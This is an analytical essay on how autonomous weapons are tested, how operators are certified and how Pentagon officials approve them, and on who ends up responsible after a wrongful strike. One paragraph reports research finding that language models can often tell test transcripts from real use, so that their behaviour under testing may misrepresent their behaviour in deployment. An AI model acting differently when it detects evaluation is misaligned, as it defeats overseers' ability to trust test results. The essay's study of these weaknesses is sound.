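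"Independent" test data can still closely resemble the training data. Two frames taken a second apart from the same drone video are nearly identical, so a program trained on one is barely tested by the other. The manual addresses this indirectly by requiring test plans to describe how the origins of the training and test data differ. Testers also build the hidden set from existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning, so it will not contain a trick that no planner has thought of.

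These procedures suit supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by people, such as pictures marked "tank" or "lorry". The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, as a drone might learn in a simulator to dodge defences. Its actions change the inputs it receives next, so testing it on a fixed set of labelled pictures cannot show how it will behave. Generative AI produces text, images or plans, and there is often no single correct answer to score them against.

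A language model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. The models distinguished tests from real use far better than chance, though less well than people did. If a system could do the same on a test range, its behavior there might be a poor guide to how it would behave in war.

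The exclusion leaves testers without a detailed operational procedure for such weapons, but they must still be tested because Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons whatever technique the engineers used. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of rules from the Department of War (formerly Defense), still showed the manual in July 2026 with its original date of December 9, 2024 and no recorded change.

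### How much can a clean record show?

In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing, together with training and doctrine, "will ensure" that autonomous weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions. In its 2023 directive, the department wrote instead that these measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, calls the new wording "a softer requirement", though the purpose stated in Section 3 is still "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. "Sufficient confidence" is more accurate, because successful trials can establish a likely upper limit on a weapon's failure rate, but no number of them can ensure that the next launch will go well.

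Suppose that a weapon has the same probability *p* of attacking the wrong thing in every trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the result of another. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

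(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a weapon completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than a few dozen, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers need 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

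Suppose a loitering munition completes 300 trials without attacking anything it should not, and the armed forces then launch 2,000 of them.

| Trials without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong engagements to expect in 2,000 launches at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2 |

So after 300 perfect trials, the evidence is still compatible with about 20 wrong engagements in the campaign. The true number may well be lower, or even zero, but an official who approves the munition on this evidence alone cannot claim to have known it would be lower.

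If the munition attacks a lorry once during the series, testers need 473 trials in total, with no other failure, before they can claim that the failure rate is below 1%. They may be tempted to look for a reason to exclude the failed trial, such as a dirty sensor. Sometimes that is fair, because engineers have found the cause of the fault and fixed it. But the repaired weapon is a new version, so strictly speaking its count of trials starts from zero.

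The same arithmetic has made self-driving cars hard to test. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it killed no more often than American drivers did. Car companies can at least test on the roads where customers will drive, while weapons testers have to simulate combat.

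Testers can get more trials from a limited budget by flying a munition's sensor past hundreds of vehicles without launching the munition, or by running millions of trials in simulation. Section 3 of the directive calls for simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. But a simulated trial is good evidence about the weapon only to the extent that the simulator is faithful. If the simulated dust scatters light differently from real dust, a million runs will give a precise failure rate for the simulated dust, which may differ from the rate in real dust. The manual therefore requires separate checks on the simulators.

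Testers can also search for failures by trying the combinations of glare, angle and camouflage that seem most likely to make the weapon fail. This finds faults much faster than random trials, so it is the better method for engineers who want to improve a weapon. But it does not produce a failure rate. If testers chose the twenty hardest cases and the weapon failed in five, that would not mean it fails a quarter of the time. A commander needs both kinds of test, and a report that mixed their results would be hard to interpret.

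The bound also shows roughly how much assurance is lost when testing is shortened. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered a new version of the directive also requires annual reviews of it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary that month how the department would reduce the risks if the revision "compresses" testing, when the Pentagon had already cut the staff of its operational test office. In the invented example, halving the number of clean trials from 300 to 150 would raise the bound from 1% to 2%, or from 20 possible wrong engagements to 40. A government might accept that increase in an emergency, but the official who accepts it should be able to state the figure.

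### When trials resemble one another and the war does not resemble them

The calculation above depends on two assumptions that real test programmes often violate. One is that the trials are independent. Suppose testers carry out the 300 launches over 20 days, 15 a day, with the same weather, terrain and target vehicles throughout each day. Software that recognises the target on the first launch of the day will probably recognise it on the other 14. In the extreme case, where every launch on a given day has the same result, the testers have only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 14%.

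Autonomous weapons that run identical software can fail in clusters in the field. Human gunners differ in eyesight, training and nerve, so they rarely all make the same mistake on the same afternoon, but two thousand identical munitions might. An average of one wrong engagement per hundred launches could mean occasional accidents over months, or a long quiet period followed by twenty attacks on one refugee convoy whose vehicles the software misidentified. A commander would plan for these two patterns very differently, but a single failure rate does not distinguish them.

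The other assumption is that *p* stays the same, which requires the war to resemble the tests. Suppose the testers divided their 300 trials evenly among ten conditions, such as desert, forest, snow and town. With only 30 trials in each, the upper bound for any one condition is about 9.5%. The munition would almost certainly have failed somewhere if it were that bad in all ten, but it could be that bad in one. If it attacked the wrong target 9.5% of the time in blowing dust and never failed in the other nine conditions, its average failure rate would be just under 1%, and it would still have a 5% chance of a perfect test record. In a war fought in blowing dust, 2,000 launches would then produce about 190 wrong engagements. The trials set no upper bound for conditions the testers never tried.

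A change in the mix of vehicles a weapon encounters can greatly increase the share of its targets that are civilian, even if it recognises each kind of vehicle as accurately as before. For example, a program might recognise 90% of enemy tanks and mistake 2% of civilian lorries for tanks. On a test range with 500 tanks and 500 lorries, it would mark 450 tanks and 10 lorries as targets, so about 2% of its targets would be civilian. On a road with 50 tanks and 950 lorries, it would mark 45 tanks and 19 lorries, so about 30% would be civilian.

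The manual calls for testers to report measures that would reveal this. Recall is the share of real targets that the program finds, and precision is the share of the things it marks as targets that are real targets. In the example, recall is 90% in both places, while precision falls from 98% to 70%. Accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the program classifies correctly, rises from 94% to nearly 98% because there are so many lorries and it gets most of them right. A reviewer who sees only the accuracy figure would conclude that the weapon works better on the road.

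The targets, settings and enemy countermeasures covered by the tests are therefore as important as the score. The manual suggests that testers measure how closely their data match the real operational environment. This is good advice for a weapon that will guard a known base, but for one that may be used in a war ten years from now, in an unknown location, testers can only compare their data with a forecast.

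### Two systems that met something new

Real recognition systems have failed in roughly this way. Patrick Tucker reported one case in *Defense One* in December 2021, based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. An experimental target-recognition program had performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" because it was right perhaps 25% of the time on the new data but rated its own confidence at about 90%.

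A general's spoken summary is weaker evidence than a test report with numbers of trials, and the program was experimental, not a fielded weapon. Its reported confidence still matters because designers sometimes propose that an autonomous weapon should attack only when its confidence is very high, and otherwise leave the decision to a human. That safeguard relies on confidence falling when the weapon meets something unfamiliar, and this program's confidence did not fall. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input if it cannot keep an engagement within the intended limits, but the weapon can do so only if it detects the problem.

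Scharre tells another story in the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), about a robot from a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Marines spent six days walking around the robot so that engineers could teach it to detect people. The next day, the engineers challenged eight Marines to approach and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for some 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

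The Marines, who had no special knowledge of machine learning, guessed that the robot had learned what a walking human looks like and stopped looking like one. This is the hardest kind of change for testers to allow for, because the enemy chooses it after seeing the weapon and will look for something the tests left out. The 2023 directive narrows the task a little by adding "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" to the 2012 version's "adaptive adversaries". A cardboard box would have to count as practicable, though probably few planners would have listed it beforehand. Since 2025 DARPA has been running a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic conditions, which should produce better evidence than a list of countermeasures drawn up at a desk.

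Neither story shows that recognition systems must fail in new conditions. Engineers can retrain them, and Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Programs have also improved a great deal on average since 2021. But it still matters where a particular program was tested, because in both cases the people involved discovered the weakness only by trying the new condition.

### Is it enough to know how a weapon behaves without knowing why?

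Tests of a learned program show how it behaves. They may establish that it mistakes a lorry for a tank twice in a hundred sightings without revealing what about those two lorries caused the errors. It is unclear whether knowing error rates amounts to the understanding needed to trace responsibility.

There is a good case that test results can satisfy the tracing condition even when nobody can explain the weapon's behavior, because the condition requires an understanding of capabilities and effects, not mechanisms. The drunk driver whose case inspired the condition is responsible for the crash without knowing how alcohol acts on the brain. Alex John London makes a similar point about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and they were right to rely on trials showing that it did.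 London thinks that medical AI should likewise have to be shown to be accurate in careful trials, and that demanding explanations could lead people to prefer less accurate systems. Testing is also needed when an explanation is available, since an engineer who knew exactly how glare disrupts a sensor would still have to measure how often it does.

The argument against relying on test results alone is that knowing how a system works helps people predict what it will do in cases they have not tried. Human bodies are similar enough that a drug trial on some patients is informative about the rest, but a weapon will meet new landscapes and an enemy who is trying to fool it. The classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies would have passed any test in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Its score would have given no reason to worry about a husky in snow, but anyone who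 knew that it was detecting snow could have predicted the mistake.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of programs that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. The programs scored almost equally well on ordinary held-out test data, but their results differed much more on "stress tests", such as blurred pictures or images from an unfamiliar type of camera. Two weapons programs from the same developers could therefore have the same test record even if only one of them would fail in dust, and the ordinary score would not show which one.

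Defenders of behavioural testing reply that the stress tests were themselves tests of behaviour. Testers can photograph the husky on grass and the wolf on snow and see whether the program's answer depends on the animal or the background. They can repaint a tank, turn it round or park a lorry in its place. If the answer changes with the tank's shadow and not with the tank, they have partly learned why the program answers as it does without examining the network's internals. Well-chosen tests may be safer than relying on software that produces explanations, since such explanations can be unfaithful to what the original program computes, as Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly, which is attractive for simple data but harder for video from a moving munition.

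US policy calls for more than an error rate but does not specify how much more. Directive 3000.09 calls for technologies that are "explainable by relevant personnel", and one of the ethical principles it repeats requires them to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". Manual 5000.101 makes interpretability, the degree to which people can interpret a model's decisions, part of the evaluation. Test strategies must also include "model cards", short documents describing a program's capabilities, limitations and measured performance. A tester could meet all these requirements with a careful account of what the program depends on, even if the network as a whole remained opaque.

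For tracing responsibility, knowing how a weapon behaves seems to be enough within the tested conditions, provided the person also knows where those conditions end. Suppose the munition failed in none of 30 trials in dust and was never tried in smoke. A tester who can state this, and can add that the failure rate in dust could still be as high as 9.5%, understands the munition's capabilities well enough to answer for recommending it in dust. Neither the tester nor anyone else who relies on those trials understands what it will do in smoke. If a system keeps learning after it enters service, even the knowledge about dust will go out of date.

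A commander who launches the munition into smoke after reading that nobody has tested it there can still be responsible for taking the gamble, because the commander knows that the outcome depends on chance, as with a coin toss. A commander who has seen only the line "300 trials, no failures" is in a different position, because that line, though true, does not show that launching into smoke is a gamble.

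## Does certifying operators give them the understanding they will be held to?

Operator certification is the best opportunity to teach the person who launches a weapon what the testers learned about it. It also links a named person to the weapon, so the certificate is likely to be one of the first documents an investigator looks for after a wrongful strike.

### What a certificate records

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the military services to certify that operators "have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures), so that they can use the weapon with judgement and within the law. The services must also set up training and review it periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

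Only the duty to certify requires a statement about operators, and that statement is about the training they have received. The weapon's limitations come up under the duty to review the training, which does not require anyone to confirm that a particular operator understands them. A service could therefore comply with both duties and have no evidence that its operators understand the weapon's limitations.

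The US Army, for example, certifies the soldiers who operate Patriot, an air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes one Patriot battalion's programme, in which soldiers work through twelve groups of tasks called Tables. They need a "Go" rating on every task for their position, some knowledge of tactics, and a pass in a simulated air battle.

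| Level | Deadline after joining the unit | Simulated battle | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table IV | 90 days | Low intensity | 5 |
| Table VIII | 180 days | Medium intensity | 11 |
| Table XII | 270 days | High intensity | 16 |

This is much better evidence than a record of classroom hours, because an investigator can find out what the soldiers did and how hard it was. But the main requirements do not include showing that soldiers can tell when Patriot has misidentified something. Table VIII is the entry standard for crews, and people Hawley and Mares interviewed compared it to a learner's permit. A crew at that level can fight a battle in which things are what they appear to be. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, an Army board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard", meaning Table VIII.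 Hawley and Mares warn commanders not to equate certification with being qualified.

A pass can also be weaker evidence of understanding when the crew has seen the scenario before. Hawley and Mares report that after a group of trainees has used a scenario about three times, they recognise it and start to game it. A certificate that does not identify the scenario therefore does not show whether the crew solved a problem or remembered the answer.

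### How long it takes to learn when the machine is wrong

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began studying Patriot crews in 2004 at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre. Hawley's team read documents, interviewed experts and watched crews train. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) estimates that an American officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire in about eight months and an enlisted assistant in about nine. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months for the equivalent job, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40. Israeli operators also had to pass periodic practical exams after certification, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

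The comparison is suggestive, but it does not show how long training should be. The American figures are estimates from conversations with experts, and the Israeli figure includes time spent serving in junior posts. Nobody compared how well the crews performed. Hawley and colleagues say that neither the Israelis nor the air traffic authorities necessarily have the right answer.

Operators' aptitude also matters. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, found that a difference of one category on the US military's aptitude test affected operators' performance at least as much as a year of experience or frequent training. After aptitude, the experience of the operator and the unit had the most consistent effect. Two soldiers with the same certificate could differ a good deal in both aptitude and experience.

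The best evidence that certification can fail to serve its purpose comes from a Patriot unit preparing to test new software in 2005 and 2006. Hawley and Mares watched the unit complete its training events while individuals and crews failed to meet their performance objectives, which a record of completed events would not have shown.

Training operators to handle surprises is difficult partly because they learn by being surprised, and any surprise soon becomes familiar. Instructors also cannot simulate faults that nobody has discovered. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agree but caution that once an unusual fault enters the course, trainees may treat it as one more routine problem instead of an example of the many ways the system could fail.

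According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, after 2003 the Army began teaching operators to question Patriot's identifications, and added incidents like those in Iraq to the training. But the training was not much longer, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. This is one insider's judgement, given without error rates, and training may have improved since. Hawley's broader doubt is harder to dismiss. After more than 35 years of working with Patriot and similar systems, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are so bad at staying alert while a machine works correctly for hours. If that is right, better training would help only to a limited extent.

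### Certificates that expire

Skills fade, so certificates usually have an expiry date. In 2017 John Pendleton of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, told senators that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June, up from 7% in January 2015 (Pendleton 2017, *Navy Readiness*). More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

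The crews had little opportunity to renew their certifications. In the Navy's planned schedules, ships based in the United States spent 26% of their time on training, while those based in Japan had no dedicated training time. Navy personnel called this approach "train on the margins". Two of the Japan-based ships, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, had fatal collisions in the summer of 2017. According to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017), the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten, though the Navy objected to the GAO's findings.

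These certifications cover whole crews and broad areas of warfare, so they are only indirect evidence about the operators of autonomous weapons. An expired certificate also does not prove that a crew is incompetent, since sailors who are constantly at sea may be better practised than those who have just passed an exam in port. But it can help trace responsibility by directing attention away from the operators, who did not write the schedule, and towards whoever sent them out, who could have checked the dates.

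### Does knowing more make people trust the machine less?

Certification is supposed to protect against automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more planes, with parts of each plane hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to decide. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

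People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident, and that people learn when to check as they gain more.

This result is a problem for short courses, since a week of instruction might take a novice to the top of the curve and leave them there. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone. Very few participants were near the top of the scale, so the 16% depends heavily on their statistical model. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants identified only about 53% of the practice planes correctly, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing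 has good reason to listen to advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy. Their study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares these cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of the recommendations they received, and the civilians after 23%. The study concludes that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and that military education may be part of the reason.

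That explanation is plausible, but there are others. The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, so they needed advice less. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. Learning about AI in general is also different from learning where a particular weapon fails.

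In some rounds, Kahn and colleagues told participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, and in others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, while the matched civilians hardly reacted to the description. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it often would be. But they assigned the description at random, so the cadets were relying on something that carried no information about whether the advice was right. An operator might do the same after a course that teaches that a weapon "passed its tests" without explaining which conditions the tests covered.

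Operators can also become less careful when a system performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Teaching operators to distrust the machine would not solve the problem, since they can also be wrong to overrule it. According to Kahn and colleagues, that happened in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

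All these participants judged advice before making a decision, so the results apply best to operators who must approve or stop an attack, and less well to someone who launches a munition and cannot control it afterwards.

### The same certificate, fair and unfair

Suppose testers have found that a loitering munition often mistakes buses for troop carriers in blowing dust. An operator launches it on a dusty day near a main road, and it destroys a bus. Her certificate, issued three months earlier, states that she was trained in the munition's capabilities and limitations and passed the evaluation.

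If the operator's course covered the dust test results, and she had to pass a simulated mission in which the right decision was not to launch, her certificate supports a fair finding against her. She launched even though she knew about the danger and had shown that she could recognise it.

Now suppose that her instructors taught only the munition's average failure rate and ran every simulated mission in clear weather. She would have the same certificate, and investigators could just as easily cite it as evidence that she knew. But she had no way of knowing about the dust, and she could reasonably assume that the Army had told her what mattered. Blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. Responsibility should trace to whoever knew about the dust results and left them out of the course.

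To distinguish these cases, an investigator needs the syllabus, the evaluation scenarios and the software version she trained on. Even the syllabus may be unclear, since it might include a slide warning only that "performance may degrade in poor visibility". That is true, but it would not tell her whether to expect one wrong attack in ten or one in a thousand, so it does less to protect the people on the bus than to shield the course's writers from blame.

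The certificate is also evidence about the person who issued it. Under Directive 3000.09, the military service certifies operators, so the officer who signs the certificate vouches for the training as well as the trainee. If the training left out a known fault, that officer should have to explain the omission, and investigators who use the certificate only against the operator overlook this.

Certification may be better at making people feel answerable for a weapon than at making them understand it. Soldiers who receive a certificate for a weapon can hardly doubt that they are responsible for its use. So even a mediocre course could ease Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's worry that commanders may not feel responsible for what a machine does. But it would then produce people like the commanders in their example, who expect to answer for a weapon whose abilities they overestimate.

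### Should commanders be certified instead?

One reply is that armed forces are certifying the wrong people. Commanders choose where and when to use a weapon, so they can keep it away from dusty roads, while an operator may have only seconds to act. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to take part in the details of shooting it down, but somebody decided well beforehand to put the system in automatic mode.

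US policy expects commanders to have the necessary knowledge but does not require anyone to certify that they have it. Directive 3000.09 tells combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, to use these weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' testing, certification and operator training. They can hardly do so without knowing what the tests covered. A 2023 political declaration on military AI calls for training both those who use such systems and those who "approve the use" of them. Kahn and colleagues say nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024.

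Dan Saxon's list of what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon is a good test of whether a certificate could cover what commanders need to know.

| What the commander must consider | What training could cover beforehand | What the commander must still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Range, accuracy and power, and possible civilians | How the weapon performed in tests | Whether civilians are there |
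| Ability to comply with the law in this battlespace | Which conditions the testers tried | Whether this place resembles them |
| Need for closer human supervision | Practice with sample missions | What this mission requires |
| Ability to deactivate the weapon immediately | The procedure, and how long it takes in drills | Whether staff are free and communications work |
| Risk of tampering or takeover | Known weaknesses and warning signs | What the enemy can do now |
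| Operators' level of training | What their certificates cover | Whether these operators are current, and on this software |

Training could help with every item on the list but could not settle any of them. A certificate could show at most that a commander knows what to ask and can understand the answers. That would still be valuable, because a commander who had learned to ask which conditions the testers tried would not be satisfied with "300 trials, no failures".

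Saxon also expected autonomous weapons to add to the demands on a general's "already taxed mental capacity". A general may command dozens of different systems, and if an Israeli officer needs 31 months to qualify on Patriot alone, nobody can expect a general to reach that standard on all of them. In-depth certification is more realistic for a battery commander with one type of weapon, but that officer may have little say over where the battery goes.

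Even if commanders were certified, operators would still need proper certification, because the last item on Saxon's list refers the commander to the operators' certificates. A general who reads "Table VIII certified" as "qualified" may send a crew with the equivalent of a learner's permit into the kind of confusing battle that nobody has prepared them for.

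## Does any one person end up with all the understanding that tracing requires?

Engineers train a loitering munition's software, testers measure its performance, lawyers review it and officials approve it. A commander then decides where to use it, and an operator launches it. The tracing condition requires at least one of these people to both know what the munition gets wrong and expect to answer for it. But the engineers know the most about the software, while most of the blame falls on the commander and operator.

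### What each person knows and signs

The table shows how knowledge and responsibility for an American munition would typically be divided among the people involved. The last column is partly inferred, because US policy does not require these people to state what they expect to be held responsible for.

| Person | What they are well placed to understand | What they sign | What they probably expect to answer for |
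|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, often at a private company | The training data and the software's weaknesses | Delivery documents | Meeting the contract |
| Tester | Behaviour in the tested conditions | A test report | The accuracy of the report |
| Legal reviewer | How the test results bear on the law | A legal opinion | The soundness of the opinion |
| Approving official | A summary of the evidence, and the reasons for wanting the weapon | An approval to develop or field it | The decision to approve |
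| Commander | The mission, the place and the enemy | Orders for its use | The attack |
| Operator | The controls, and whatever the course covered | Often nothing, since the service issues the certificate | The launch |

All of these people might sincerely feel accountable without any of them feeling accountable for a bus that the munition destroys by mistake. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which a person has to explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and the person may face consequences. The people in the table answer to different forums. A developer explains delays and defects to a contracting office, a lawyer answers to more senior lawyers, and a commander may have to face a court martial. The contracting office will want to know whether the software met its specification, and if it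 did, the developer may never have to think about the bus.

In the earlier example, a munition often mistakes buses for troop carriers in blowing dust. The testers' report gives separate failure rates for ten conditions, with the highest rate in dust. The lawyer's opinion quotes the average rate and advises care in poor visibility. The approving officials confirm that a legal review exists and approve the munition for use against vehicles in desert terrain. The commander receives the approval and the training material, neither of which mentions buses. Nobody lies, and everyone passes on what seems relevant to the next person's job, but a finding that should have stopped some launches never reaches the commander.

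Even careful people can lose a warning this way. There are four handovers between the tester and the operator, so if each person has a 90% chance of passing the warning on in a usable form, the chance that it reaches the operator is 0.9^4, or about 66%. At 80% per handover, the chance is only 41%. These figures are invented, and real warnings sometimes skip a step, but shortening the route may still help more than urging everyone to take care. The commander is three handovers from the tester, so at 90% per handover the warning has a 73% chance of arriving. A direct briefing from the tester would raise this to 90%. Without the briefing, each person on the route would have to be about 97% reliable to achieve the same result.

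International negotiators have recognized the need for understanding but have been less precise about who should have it. A UN expert group's draft on autonomous weapons, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would have states ensure understanding of a weapon's capabilities and limitations through testing and through training for the "responsible chain of command" and operators. The people who run the tests are rarely the people who take the training, so a state could do both without the dust results reaching commanders or operators.

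### The American senior review

The United States has a procedure that could bring the scattered knowledge together. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, some autonomous weapons need approval from three top Pentagon officials before formal development and from three before fielding. For major programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering the weapon for production. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, including prototypes that forces use operationally but not tests or exercises.

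The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both approvals, each time with a different third official. For each approval, the three must verify seven points, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
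| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow this, along with lawful use |
| Limits on an engagement | The design keeps engagements within the intended time, area and other limits, or makes the weapon stop or seek operator input | No separate point |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate point |
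| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security features are in place, and so is a regime to monitor changes in use, data and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests to a sufficient standard | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training | No separate point | Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it to understand the weapon's limitations |
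| Controls and displays | No separate point | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Only the development column lists the risk to bystanders separately, and at that stage the three officials have a design and a test plan but no results from the finished weapon. Before fielding, when somebody may know about the buses, the points on lawful use, testing and failures cover this risk only indirectly. A careful official would raise it anyway, but could verify all seven points without seeing a figure for buses.

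The change of official matters for a similar reason. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees and evaluates developmental testing, so that office probably knows a good deal about the munition's technical faults. But the under secretary approves the weapon before most of the testing and takes no part in the fielding decision. The office's knowledge can still reach those who make that decision through a working group that supports both reviews. The group includes representatives of the under secretary's office, the operational testers, the Pentagon's general counsel, its chief AI officer and the joint staff. Everyone in the group must be a federal employee or a serving member of the armed forces, so an engineer from the company that trained the software cannot join. The directive neither forbids nor requires the group to invite such an engineer to a meeting.

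### Weapons that the three officials never see

Four classes of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, by engaging materiel (equipment as opposed to people) to stop sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
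- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming

The case for exempting defensive weapons is that an operator watches them and their job is narrow. But Patriot, the air-defence system whose units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would appear to qualify for this exemption when it defends a base, since aircraft count as materiel even though they carry people. Lower-level officials approve an exempt weapon through ordinary procedures, and the Pentagon's acquisition rules should require somebody to document why the exemption applies. That document would help an investigator find who classified the weapon, but that person need not have learned how often it misidentifies aircraft.

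An armed service that wants a weapon must submit it for senior review if the weapon requires one, and can ask the working group whether it does. A modified weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If a munition has learned to recognise tanks with tyres on them, somebody has to decide whether the difference is "substantial". Whoever decides that it is not takes on part of the approving officials' job, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

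In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only that review, so the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon, have lawyers review it and certify its operators still apply. However, the deputy secretary does not have to verify the seven points before granting a waiver, and the directive sets no expiry date for waivers. A waiver could therefore show that one very senior person chose to take the risk, but not that this person knew what the risk was.

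### Do the approving officials understand the weapon or vouch for others?

Three of the seven points that officials must verify before fielding concern other people's ability to understand or control the weapon: that training is adequate, that operators can understand the displays, and that commanders and operators can exercise judgement. Read literally, the directive requires the officials to attest that others can meet the tracing condition. They do not have to declare that they themselves understand what the munition does in dust.

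However, an official can hardly judge whether a course teaches the munition's limitations without knowing what they are. An official who takes the verification seriously would have to read the test results, or at least question someone who had. The directive also requires all three officials to verify all seven points, so none of them can fairly claim that the problem of buses in dust was a colleague's responsibility.

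The three officials probably satisfy the weak reading of the tracing condition, which requires only that somebody be in a position to understand. They can demand any test report, and they have a working group to explain it. The strong reading requires actual understanding, which depends on how the officials are briefed. They would satisfy it if they received a table of failure rates by condition and argued about the dust figure, but not if they received a slide with seven green ticks, even though they could sign an identical approval in both cases.

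It is also uncertain whether these officials feel answerable for what the munition does. Anyone who signs an approval at this level surely knows that Congress and the press may ask about it. But the officials may expect to defend the decision to field the munition ("it met every requirement"), not to answer for the people on a particular bus. Under secretaries are also political appointees who usually leave with their administration, while a weapon can stay in service for decades. Everyone who approved the munition may have left the Pentagon by the time of the strike.

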